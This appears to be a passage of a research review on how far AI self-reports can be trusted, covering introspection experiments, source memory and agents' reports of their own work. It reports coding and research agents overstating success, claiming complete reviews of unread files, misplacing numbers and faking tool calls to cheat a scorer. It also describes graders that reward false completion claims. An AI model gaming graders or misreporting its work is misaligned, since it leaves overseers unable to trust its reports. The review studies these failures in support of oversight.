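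Telling the models whether they were right didn't reliably help. Llama 3.3 became slightly more accurate in the shorter conversations, but it began to state higher confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The smallest Gemma model began to reverse its answers, tending to call its own words supplied and supplied words its own. Across all the models, confidence after a delay was almost no guide to whether a particular answer was right.

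A delay also affects a model differently than a person, since the earlier turns can remain in the context word for word. The researchers left the context length at the software's default. If the software cut off the beginning of some longer conversations, the models had no way to find the answer. The experiment is convincing evidence that these models lose track of sources in practice, but weaker evidence about why.

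Recognizing its own words has little to do with whether a model can tell if a claim was derived or memorized. A word made up to pair with "bread" is neither a calculation nor a fact, and the only question is who contributed it. Even a model that recognized all its own words might not know whether it had calculated a figure or recalled it.

### Does memorization make models overconfident?

Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Mirage of Mastery*, come closer to that question. They suspected that a model may conclude it can solve a type of problem because it remembers the solution to a similar one, much as a medical student who has memorized old cases might expect to diagnose new patients. They asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that they were confident of solving, and then to confirm that they could.

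They made three altered versions of each problem by replacing technical terms, translating the instructions into German, French or Spanish, changing the numbers by about 15% and reordering lists. The model then had to solve each version or declare it infeasible. Their score is the proportion of altered versions that it declared infeasible:

| Model | All subjects | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.84 |
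| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Large | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.42 |

These models' assessments of what they could do were clearly unstable. If a model says it can solve a problem but not most close variants of it, its assessments of its own abilities are unreliable, whatever the cause.

Kale and Nadadur attribute the inconsistency to memorization, which they inferred from changes in the models' judgments. They didn't check whether the original problems were in the training data, or compare memorized problems with new ones. The alterations could also have made some problems unsolvable. If a problem lists three ingredients that make up 100% of a mixture, changing each number by 15% may leave it without a sensible answer. The researchers checked 10% of the altered problems by hand. A model might also be more likely to reject a problem when the prompt offers "infeasible"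 as an option. Memorization could plausibly inflate a model's estimate of its own ability, but the study doesn't show that it does.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) measured memorization more directly. Nine models received the beginning of well-known riddles and had to continue them word for word. Models that could reproduce more of the riddles also solved more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The researchers then altered the riddles so that the familiar answers no longer applied. Memorization predicted better results on the originals and worse results on the altered versions, as one would expect if the models were recalling answers. But the researchers inferred this from the models' results, and the test doesn't show whether the models could have recognised that they were recalling answers.

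### Remembered or worked out?

None of these experiments tests how accurately a model can say whether it worked out an answer or remembered it. The nurse might want to ask the model this about the 1,050 mg, because a remembered total may belong to a different patient.

A model's written reasoning wouldn't settle whether it derived an answer or recalled it. Thinking before answering may help a model find a stored fact instead of deriving a new one, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that this is mainly what it does for factual questions. In the paper's example, the answer to a question about the band Oasis is the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A model might infer this from the band's home city and the city's clubs. Or it might have stored the answer all along, and writing about the band's early years in Manchester might help it recall the name. The text could look much the same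 in both cases, although only the first involves a derived claim.

A model may also recall an answer and work it out at the same time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites evidence that models can reach the same conclusion by several internal routes. If a model recalls that 12 times 12 is 144 and also calculates it, "I remembered it" and "I worked it out" are both incomplete. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found a closer connection between recall and reasoning in small models trained on data that included wrong answers, some of them to four-digit additions. The models memorized the wrong answers but still relied on the machinery they used to add correctly to produce them. If a model has to report either recall or reasoning as its source, even an honest report may therefore be too crude.

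A report can also be right about the kind of source and wrong about the details. A blog post, *Sabrina Hossenfelder looks at Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2025), describes an addition that Anthropic's researchers traced inside the model. Claude said it had added the ones and carried the 1, the method taught in school, but the tracing showed a different process that relied partly on approximation. Claude had apparently calculated the sum, so "I calculated it" would have been a fair source report, but its account of the calculation was wrong.

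Probes meant to separate recall from reasoning are easy to misread. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but the format of the prompts explained all of its success. The model's reasoning behaviour didn't differ between the three kinds. Nabi's results with maths and trivia questions raise a similar doubt.

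A better experiment would start with a single kind of problem and test which answers the model calculates without relying on its own account, as the nurse could by changing the patient's weight. The researchers could then return to the original problem, ask the model whether it calculated or remembered the answer, and compare its reply with the test results. To study the mechanism, they could use Afendulev and colleagues' method. Hong and colleagues improved models' answers by shifting internal activity along their direction between recall and reasoning, but didn't test whether the same shift changes what a model says about how it got its answer. If it does, a model's "I worked it out" would at least depend on something inside the model related to reasoning.

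## Is a model's report about its own inner workings firsthand evidence?

As far as anyone has shown, a model's report about its own inner workings is usually not firsthand evidence. A chatbot can fluently tell a user how it solved a problem, or whether it has feelings, without drawing on anything inside it, because its training text is full of people describing their own minds and its developers have trained it on sample answers about chatbots. In some experiments, models' reports did depend on the internal states they described, but only in narrow tasks and often unreliably. When a model says where it got a factual answer, such as "I got this from the file", that report may also not reflect how it produced the answer.

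### Two conditions

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) sets two conditions that a self-report must meet to count as evidence for what it says. The **reference condition** is that "I" refers to the system producing the report. The philosopher John Perry explained the idea with a shopper who has a torn sack of sugar. The shopper may know that whoever has the torn sack is making a mess, but he can't think "I am making a mess" until he realises that the sack is his.

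The **causation condition** requires that the state a report describes helped produce the report. If a friend comes in and says it's raining, the rain is part of the reason she says so. You learn nothing about today's weather from a recording of her saying the same words last week, even if it is raining. One test is whether the report would have been different if the state had been different and the question the same.

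### Who taught the model to say "I"?

To find out where models' statements about themselves come from, Šekrst needed models whose developers had published saved copies from different points in training, called checkpoints. The Pythia and OLMo 2 families were suitable. Šekrst ran 40 test items on 66 checkpoints from the text-prediction phase of training and on three later stages of OLMo 2. This produced about 90,000 continuations. Šekrst also counted how often certain phrases occur in four bodies of training text:

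| Phrase (occurrences per billion tokens) | Pythia's training text | Web text like OLMo 2's | Example dialogues | Preferred and rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

Šekrst had predicted that OLMo 2 would pick up the habit of denying consciousness from web pages about chatbots. It didn't, even after four trillion tokens. At that stage, 74% of its first-person descriptions of itself as an AI came in reply to prompts that set up a story calling for a chatbot. The change came with the example dialogues, only about 0.65 billion tokens, when the share of continuations in which the model described itself as an AI rose from 1.8% to 31.1%.

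The finished assistant's answers depended on how the request was worded. It said no in 23 of 25 attempts when asked "Are you conscious?" When Šekrst demanded one word without hedging, it said no 15 times and yes 9 times. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious 19 times. When asked for a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with river walks and morning birdsong. The share of continuations in which it described itself as an AI fell from 33.8% to 5.2% when the hidden markers that show the start of an assistant's turn were removed.

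### Why a denial is no better than a confession

Šekrst argues that a model's statement "I am not conscious" is no better as evidence than "I am conscious," which is easy to dismiss as imitation. During training, people compare two answers and choose the better one, but they can't see whether the model has any feelings. If its denials were false, this training would not detect the error, and the model would deny having feelings just as often. Anyone who quotes the denial as confirmation is therefore quoting the example dialogues the model was trained on. The argument doesn't affect a sceptic who never relied on the model's word. Šekrst also applies it to trained hedging, which matters because Anthropic, in its published guidance, asks Claude to express uncertainty about whether it is conscious.

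People also learn from others how to talk about feelings, so learned wording can't be enough to disqualify a report. Human reports have independent support. For instance, people's reports change in regular ways as a stimulus gets stronger. Šekrst would accept a machine's report on similar grounds, and borrows the courtroom term "admissible" for one that passes three tests:

- Its content stays the same when someone rephrases the question or adds a false presupposition.
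- "I" refers to the system under all those phrasings.
- Either no training stage made the wording the system's default, or changing some internal state changes the report while the prompt stays the same.

In the last test, researchers must identify the state independently of the reports. Suppose they find a pattern of internal activity by comparing answers that affirm consciousness with answers that deny it. If strengthening the pattern produces more affirmations, they have found what controls the answer, but they haven't shown that the answer describes anything else.

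None of the reports in the study passed all three tests. But the models had only 410 million to 1.4 billion weights, far fewer than leading assistants. Šekrst also says only that the causation condition has not been met, which is a weaker claim than that no internal state contributes to the reports. The tracing is convincing for these models, but repeating it for a leading assistant would require training text that its developer hasn't published.

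### A schoolbook account of a sum

A model's account of work it did itself may still be secondhand. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the total while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. But Claude wrongly said it had used the school method of carrying the 1.

Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do them "in its head" without such guidance. If so, Claude works out the total itself, but its explanation accurately describes how people add, not how Claude does. The explanation fails the causation condition, since Claude would presumably have given the same one if it had remembered the total.

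The nurse can ignore the explanation and check the sum, but the explanation would mislead someone who used it to predict Claude's mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, while a bad estimate could be wrong in either direction and give 85 or 105. People make similar errors about themselves. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people confidently explain their own behaviour by causes that had nothing to do with it. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of what Claude computes, so the traced paths may be incomplete.

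### Planting a thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested the causation condition by changing Claude's internal states and asking it about them. For example, he recorded the model's internal activity while it read text in capital letters, subtracted its activity on a comparison text, and added the difference to its activity in a conversation about something else. In the prompt, he told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it noticed one.

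Claude Opus 4.1 said that it detected an injected thought, which it connected with loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything from which it could have inferred it. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named injected concepts about 20% of the time. Šekrst notes that there were almost no false alarms and accepts the result as a real example of a report that depends on an internal state.

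For a model's report to count as introspective, Lindsey requires it to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes through an internal route, not through the model reading its own earlier output. The model must also register the state before putting it into words. If researchers stimulate whatever makes a model say "love", it may complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word without having registered anything. A question about whether it detects an unexpected thought is harder to answer without registering the state, but Lindsey says his evidence on this last requirement is only indirect. The model he tested also called the injected thought "overly intense", a detail it may have made up. A single report can therefore mix details that depend on the model's state with details that don't.

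In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation, where it made no sense. When asked about it, Claude said the word was an accident. But if he had also planted the concept of bread in Claude's earlier internal activity, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Claude apparently used that activity to judge whether the word was its own, so anyone able to alter the activity could make it claim words it hadn't chosen.

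### Preferences that nobody stated

Planted thoughts are artificial, and a more natural question is why a model chose one thing over another. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, including Macbeth, who was shopping for a flat. Each character had five random preference weights between −100 and 100, such as how much ceiling height mattered. The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights.

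In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature. The reported weights correlated at 0.54 with the weights that guided GPT-4o's choices, and at 0.50 for the smaller model, where 1 would be a perfect match. The original models, which hadn't seen the choices, scored 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. Training on examples of accurate reports raised both scores to about 0.75.

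The reports clearly contain information about the models' choices. But a model might have stored "Macbeth likes high ceilings" as a fact while learning to make those choices, and could then recite the fact without observing any of its own decisions. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models introspect.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a common cause behind the choices and the reports. They trained an open model with 32 billion weights on similar choices and saved two copies, one earlier in training than the other. Both copies chose well and neither was trained in self-report, but the earlier copy's reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25, compared with 0.83 for the later copy. The researchers then built 32 pairs of models on these copies and measured which internal parts mattered for choosing and which for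 reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the overlap averaged 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others. This suggests that the accurate reports drew on some of the same stored information as the choices.

When Atkinson and colleagues trained six sizes of the same model family in the standard way, all of them learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately. This is a good reason not to assume that Šekrst's results hold for much larger models.

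### Is noticing something odd enough?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object that Lindsey compared only normal trials with injected ones. A model could do just as well on those trials by detecting only that something was unusual, without recognising that somebody had altered its internal activity. They added "gaslight" trials, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any injection. Four open models often reported injections on these trials, even when told to distinguish the prompt's influence from an injection. The models behaved as if they could detect something unusual but not identify its cause. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on Lindsey's Claude models because outsiders have no access to those models' internal activity.

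Singh and colleagues also want evidence that the model represents its own state as a state. A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a limit might detect injections reliably, but few people would say it was reflecting on itself. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) makes a different criticism, that models can detect that something happened without being able to identify the injected concept.

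Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task to meet some of these objections. They kept the text fixed, injected a concept at one of ten positions or not at all, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". When a concept was injected, three open models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. The researchers had selected concepts that the models located well, so these figures probably overstate how well the models locate concepts in general. They also found one small group of internal components that affected whether a model reported a change, and another that affected which position it named.

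Zou and colleagues hold that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's requirements, so the two sides disagree partly about what "introspection" means. Detecting an anomaly is useful evidence that something has happened, but it is much weaker support for a report that names a particular feeling or motive.

### Would an outsider do as well?

Testing for **privileged access** is a fairer way to settle much of this dispute. A model has privileged access if it knows something about itself that an outsider with the same evidence does not. If an outsider predicts the model as well as the model predicts itself, the model's self-report adds nothing the outsider couldn't have supplied.

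*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a self-report that looks like introspection but isn't firsthand evidence. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how random their choice of words is. A model that has just written a sentence can sometimes identify its own temperature, but a different model shown the same prompt and sentence does just as well, because wild prose suggests a high temperature to any reader.

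Felix Binder and colleagues found a more promising case when they trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character, without writing the answers out. Each model predicted these features better than another model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could do this by silently working out its answer and looking at the second character. This would give it an advantage over the other model, but wouldn't show that it knew *why* it gave that answer.

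The choice of outsider matters as well. A stranger may predict you badly just because the stranger is unlike you, so a twin makes a better comparison. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers they started from. For pairs of sentences, they measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was how much more probable the model made one sentence than the other. The reported measure came from asking it which was better, or whether each was acceptable. For a model A and an outsider B, they compared two correlations:

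r(A's reports, A's probabilities) and r(A's reports, B's probabilities)

If model A has privileged access to its own workings, its reports should match its own probabilities better than they match model B's, even when B is nearly identical to A. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. A's reports matched B's probabilities better the more B resembled A, and they matched A's own no better than this similarity would predict. A second experiment, on predicting words, gave the same result. The models had not been trained to report on themselves and were asked only about language, so the finding doesn't rule out privileged access in other cases.

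Resemblance may explain some positive results too. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers helped others predict their behaviour more than explanations by outside models did, even stronger ones. But the outsiders came from different model families, so none was a near-twin. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did include close relatives. They trained several models to describe what patterns of activity inside Llama-3.1-8B represent, and gave each of them the patterns themselves:

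| Model giving the description | Agreement with reference descriptions (out of 100) | Score on general internal activity (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, much larger (best version) | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another family | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Li and colleagues take the results as evidence of privileged access because the model beat a far larger one. But the model's predecessor did equally well, which suggests that the advantage comes from having similar internals.

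The simplest outside check on a model's self-report is a classifier that sees only the input. Singh and colleagues used one to re-examine a study in which models predicted how strongly they leaned towards a remembered fact or a false claim in the context. The models were right 42% to 54% of the time, and a classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% to 57% of the time. A model could therefore seem to detect a conflict between its memory and a document when it was only responding to the names.

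The strictest version of the test keeps the text the same while the internal state changes. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, used models that send each piece of text to a few of their many internal "experts". The models were trained to report which expert ranked highest, and they learned to do this fairly well. Sometimes two experts were almost tied, and tiny rounding differences between two ways of running the same text changed which one came first. In these cases, the models usually named one of the two but were effectively guessing which. When Geiping deliberately changed the ranking, the models' reports mostly stayed more accurate than chance, but not when a random expert replaced the top one.

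## Do models report truthfully what they did and checked?

AI systems often misreport what they did and checked, at least on long tasks. In one sample of real programming work, more than a third of their reports contained a false or unsupported claim, though some narrower tests found few or none. Because these reports describe outward acts, such as opening a file or running a test, researchers can compare them with a log without looking inside the model.

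Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands to do programming tasks. "I ran the tests" is about as close as a model comes to firsthand testimony, because it describes the agent's own act, and the command and its result are usually still in the context when the agent reports. But many agents can pass part of a job to other agents, called subagents, and "I reviewed every file" then rests partly on what the subagents reported. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

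### A database that still had no tables

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied conversations between developers and coding agents on real projects. In one conversation, a developer complained that a program's database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before the rest of the program looked for them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's code threw away every block of database commands because each began with a comment, and the agent discovered this only after the developer challenged it. The agent had edited the program, so a log of its edits would have confirmed that part of the report.

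To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues collected cases in which a user disputed a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. They sorted 339 disputed claims into four categories. A few claims belong to more than one:

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after the agent sent the finished changes to the wrong repository |
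| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The to-do list grew from 6 items to 14, when four new items had made it 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | One audio component caused the silence, when no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The new version was "deployed and healthy", based on a health check of the old one |

These shares cover only the errors that users noticed. A developer soon notices that a program still crashes after an agent says it is fixed, but may never learn that the agent gave the wrong reason for a bug. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of all errors than of the errors users noticed.

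To measure how common the problem is, the researchers sampled 435 other reports, whether or not anyone had complained about them. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%, and three or more in 57. One researcher compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. They left claims unresolved when the records were insufficient to judge them, so the figure may be too low. The developers had chosen to share logs from public projects, so the figure may not apply to work inside companies.

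In the disputed cases, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity. A few long cases raised the average time, and the median was 5.57 minutes.

### False, or more than the record shows?

Yang and colleagues count a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicts it or if it goes beyond what the record establishes. The to-do list case is a contradiction, because the directory listing showed ten items. In another case, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin for 19 milliseconds with a stand-in for the real program, then assured the user that it should start normally. Nothing in the record contradicted this, but the test hadn't involved the real program's services. The plugin hung when the user tried it, but the assurance would have gone beyond the record even if the plugin had started.

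A claim that goes beyond the record can therefore be true, just as the crime victim who picked number three in the line-up may have accused the right man. The knowledge norm would forbid both kinds of claim, but they need different corrections. The agent with the to-do list had to change a number, while the agent with the plugin could have kept its test result and added that it hadn't yet tried the real program.

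Whether a report is accurate can depend on a detail of the output. One agent ran a program that checks code for errors, but kept only the lines containing the word "Checked". This left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." The remaining line shows that the check ran and changed nothing, but it doesn't rule out errors, and a later check found one.

An agent doesn't need a separate test for everything it says. In one report, an agent said that an installation command had created a particular file. The file hadn't existed before, and the command, which normally creates it, had succeeded. The researchers accepted the claim, although the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. This seems right, since people report the ordinary results of their actions in the same way.

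FaithDetector, the researchers' automatic checker, rejected that claim. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to pick out the claims in a report and compare each one with the records from before the report. On 2,356 claims that the researchers had labelled, 90.93% of those it flagged really were unfaithful (its precision), and it caught 86.98% of all the unfaithful ones (its recall). A standard score called F1 combines the two:

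F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 88.91% for unfaithful claims and 97.21% for faithful ones. The average of the two, called macro-F1, is 93.06%. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it scored 80.42% and caught only 59.71% of them. The detector is useful, but it misses about one unfaithful claim in eight. The same team devised the categories, labelled the claims and built the detector, and they acknowledge that their labels and the detector may share errors.

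### Real numbers in the wrong place

AI research agents run experiments and write papers about them. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined a public collection of 135 such papers, of which an AI judge had failed 114 on research integrity. People often describe failures like these as invented results. To find out whether that was accurate, the researchers took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and looked for their origins in the agents' files:

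| What they found | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The file gives the number for the result that the paper describes | 158 |
| The number belongs to a different experiment, measure or run | 47 |
| No file supports the number | 6 |
| The number is a setting or an extraction error, not a result | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were real values that the papers attached to the wrong thing. The sample included extra numbers that an automatic checker had already certified, and correcting for this lowered the estimated share to 81%. One paper credited its proposed method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline method it was compared against. Another gave 1.57 as a multiplier for the operations in a quantum circuit, but in the agent's files that number was a time in seconds.

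Searching the files for each number would catch few of these errors. That test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because most of them appear somewhere in the files. The six missing numbers don't prove fabrication, since an agent may have calculated a value without saving it, and some of the six came from earlier publications.

The papers also misdescribed what the agents had done. The AI judge found one that claimed ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine, and another that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may describe a method its logs show it never ran, and that readers may be unable to tell from the paper alone. In that study, an AI judge that could open the code, logs and data found 80.7% of the failures human experts had identified, while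 one that saw only the transcript found 63.5%. The first judge also had more detailed instructions, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference.

A model can also mix numbers from memory with numbers from data. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) describe 28 incidents involving climate and environmental research agents that their group built. One agent stated that an inland city was "approximately 392 kilometres from the nearest coastline", but the data it had been given contained no such distance. The model had recalled the figure from its training. It was roughly right, but readers couldn't distinguish it from the numbers that came from data. Its precision also made it sound more like a measurement than "about 400 kilometres" would have.

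A report can also match the log and still be wrong. In another incident, a software change broke one system's literature search, and the system recorded each crash as a search with no results. It then told users that it had found no relevant documents. If the nurse's drug-interaction database failed in this way, the assistant could report that it had checked and found nothing, and the report would match the log. The catalogue contains only failures that the group happened to record, so it can't show how often either problem occurs.

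### Why do the rates differ so much?

Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models long but feasible reviews, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked them to explain how they had scoped the work. Every set of files fitted within the model's context. The researchers counted a file as read if a single line unique to it had entered the agent's context, yet in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file completely unread. Most of the reports on these incomplete reviews didn't admit the gap, and 52.8% explicitly claimed a complete review.

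Agents that made these false claims missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. In a separate experiment, agents covered more files when they were required to use subagents. But when their reviews were still incomplete, they failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of reports, depending on the model.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates in *Knowing When to Stop*. They gave Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model, programming tasks in environments with faults it couldn't repair, such as files it had no permission to change. When the agent finished, it had to state whether it had verified its work, and "no" was an acceptable answer, which probably made honesty easier than in a free-form report.

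Two other studies show how much the choice of runs matters. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared agents' closing messages with their command logs on small programming tasks. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined the final reports from runs that had failed.

| Study | What counted as a problem | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Any claim the record contradicts or doesn't support | Sampled reports on real work | 162 of 435 |
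| Smyth and colleagues | Claiming a complete review, or not disclosing the gap | Reviews with an unread file | 622 of 774 |
| Chen and colleagues | Claiming verification without a relevant check after the last edit | All runs with one of five faults | 13 of 510 at first, 22 of 510 over whole runs |
| *Low-Cost Assays* | Claiming tests passed without running any, hiding a destructive command, or saying almost nothing after an edit | 18 runs for each setup | None for most, 2 for Claude Code, 5 for Gemini CLI |
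| *Finding the Right Fit* | Saying that every requirement had been verified | Failed runs with a final report | 35 of 35 |

The 622 misleading reports came from 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, but this rate doesn't apply to ordinary reports. Smyth and colleagues made the reviews demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The 35 out of 35 result doesn't mean that agents' claims of verification are always false, because the researchers started with failures.

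The low rates also call for caution because Chen and colleagues based them on all 510 runs, including those in which the agent never claimed to have verified anything, and a single AI assistant reviewed the claims. They also tried software that reminded the agent of errors it had met. The count fell from 13 to 5 in the first phase but rose from 22 to 32 over whole runs, which included work after the researchers had cleared a fault at the agent's request. With the reminders, the agent asked for help more often, so it had more opportunities to make such claims later.

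In the researchers' larger experiment with eight models, agents claimed verification 5,674 times. An audit supported 37 of these claims, contradicted 17 and left 5,620 unresolved. The share that the records contradict could therefore be anywhere from 0.3% (17 of 5,674) to 99.3% (5,637 of 5,674). Because the audit resolved only 54 claims, the low count of known errors is not evidence that errors are rare.

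Studies also differ on whether an honest mistake counts. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) uses "false success claim" for cases in which an agent saw a check pass and declared the task done, but the work failed final grading. Smyth and colleagues wouldn't count this as overclaiming if the agent had done everything it reported. Such cases can be hard for an agent to avoid. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes 184 cases in which agents claimed success after their last test run passed, but had missed a fault. In 93 of them, the passing tests were the project's own.

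*Incident-Arena* (2026) shows how much a change in the task can affect the rate of false reports. An agent repaired a database fault in all 17 runs of the normal task and reported each repair correctly. In a modified version, a hidden process restored the fault about once a second, and the agent falsely reported success in 11 of 17 runs. In each of those 11 runs, it had tested the database during the brief moment when it worked. The agent had firsthand evidence that its test had succeeded, but it concluded too much from that one test.

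Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed the work was complete. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for the final version of a program, though it had never run that version.

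### What do the developers' rules require?

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Claude should be helpful while avoiding deceptive actions. It also says that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with", as quoted in the forum post *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*. Honesty isn't one of the constitution's hard constraints, but Anthropic wants it to work almost like one.

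This rule clearly forbids an agent from saying that it ran tests when it knows it didn't. It probably also forbids failing to mention unread files when the user has asked which files the agent covered. It applies less clearly to the agent that tested its database repair once and believed the fault was gone, since an honest mistake isn't a lie. Most norms of assertion would also require that agent to have had good enough grounds.

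The Model Spec, which contains OpenAI's rules for its models, includes default behaviours for honesty and factuality (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). Falsely claiming to have completed a check would conflict with any ordinary standard of honesty. But OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as partly a target and doesn't claim that the company's models already follow it perfectly.

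Anthropic and OpenAI also treat false claims of having completed a task as faults when they evaluate their models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's reports on its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours.

### Why training may reward "done"

Training may reward a model for convincingly describing work it hasn't finished if the person or program grading the work can't tell the difference.

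Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a review that looks complete, 0.4 for an honest report that some files remain unread, and nothing for a false claim it detects. If it detects one false claim in five, falsely claiming a complete review earns an average of 0.8 points, twice the score of the honest report. The honest report would score higher only if the grader detected more than 60% of false claims. Finishing the review would also earn 1 point, but finishing a long review takes much more work than claiming to have finished it.

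Smyth and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for their results. The other is that the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported. Doing the work and saying it was done would then always have been rewarded together, so a model could have learned either habit, and the difference would appear only on harder tasks. The experiments didn't test either explanation.

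Some evidence suggests that graders can cause the problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues describe a related case, in which a model trained to predict the output of software tools learned to insert assurances of success. These raised its scores from an AI judge without making its predictions more accurate.

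OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. This hasn't solved the problem in its later models. Smyth and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-5.6, released after that change, and found that 93.6% of the models' reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. The test can't show whether the figure would have been higher without such training.

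Reading the log as well as the final report helps graders only if agents can't alter the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident where OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their records, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

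## Do models keep "someone said" apart from "it is so"?

Models only partly separate the two. Most tested models change their estimates a little less when a claim is presented as something "someone said" than when it is presented as fact. But the difference hardly depends on how reliable the source is, and several models treat copies of one report as extra evidence. An assistant that treats hearsay and fact alike is unlikely to tell the nurse which one she is getting.

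### The same sentence, learned or reported

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short description of a scene and asked how likely a statement about it was. In separate conversations, the models answered again with one more sentence added. It began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Each statement had one extra sentence that supported it and one that counted against it, so Jhang could measure how far the estimates moved in the right direction:

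movement = ½ × (estimate with the supporting sentence − estimate with the opposing sentence)

A model that answers 90% with the supporting sentence and 40% with the opposing one has a movement of 25 points. Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings, on 120 or 240 statements. When the sentences came as fact, the average movement was between 16.1 and 28.9 points. "Someone said that" reduced it in 13 of the 15 configurations, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b and a small Qwen model. Six of the configurations show the range:

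| Model | Movement when learned (points) | Reduction when reported (points) | Estimates that moved the wrong way, learned → reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | 28.3 | 4.1 | 5.0% → 7.9% |
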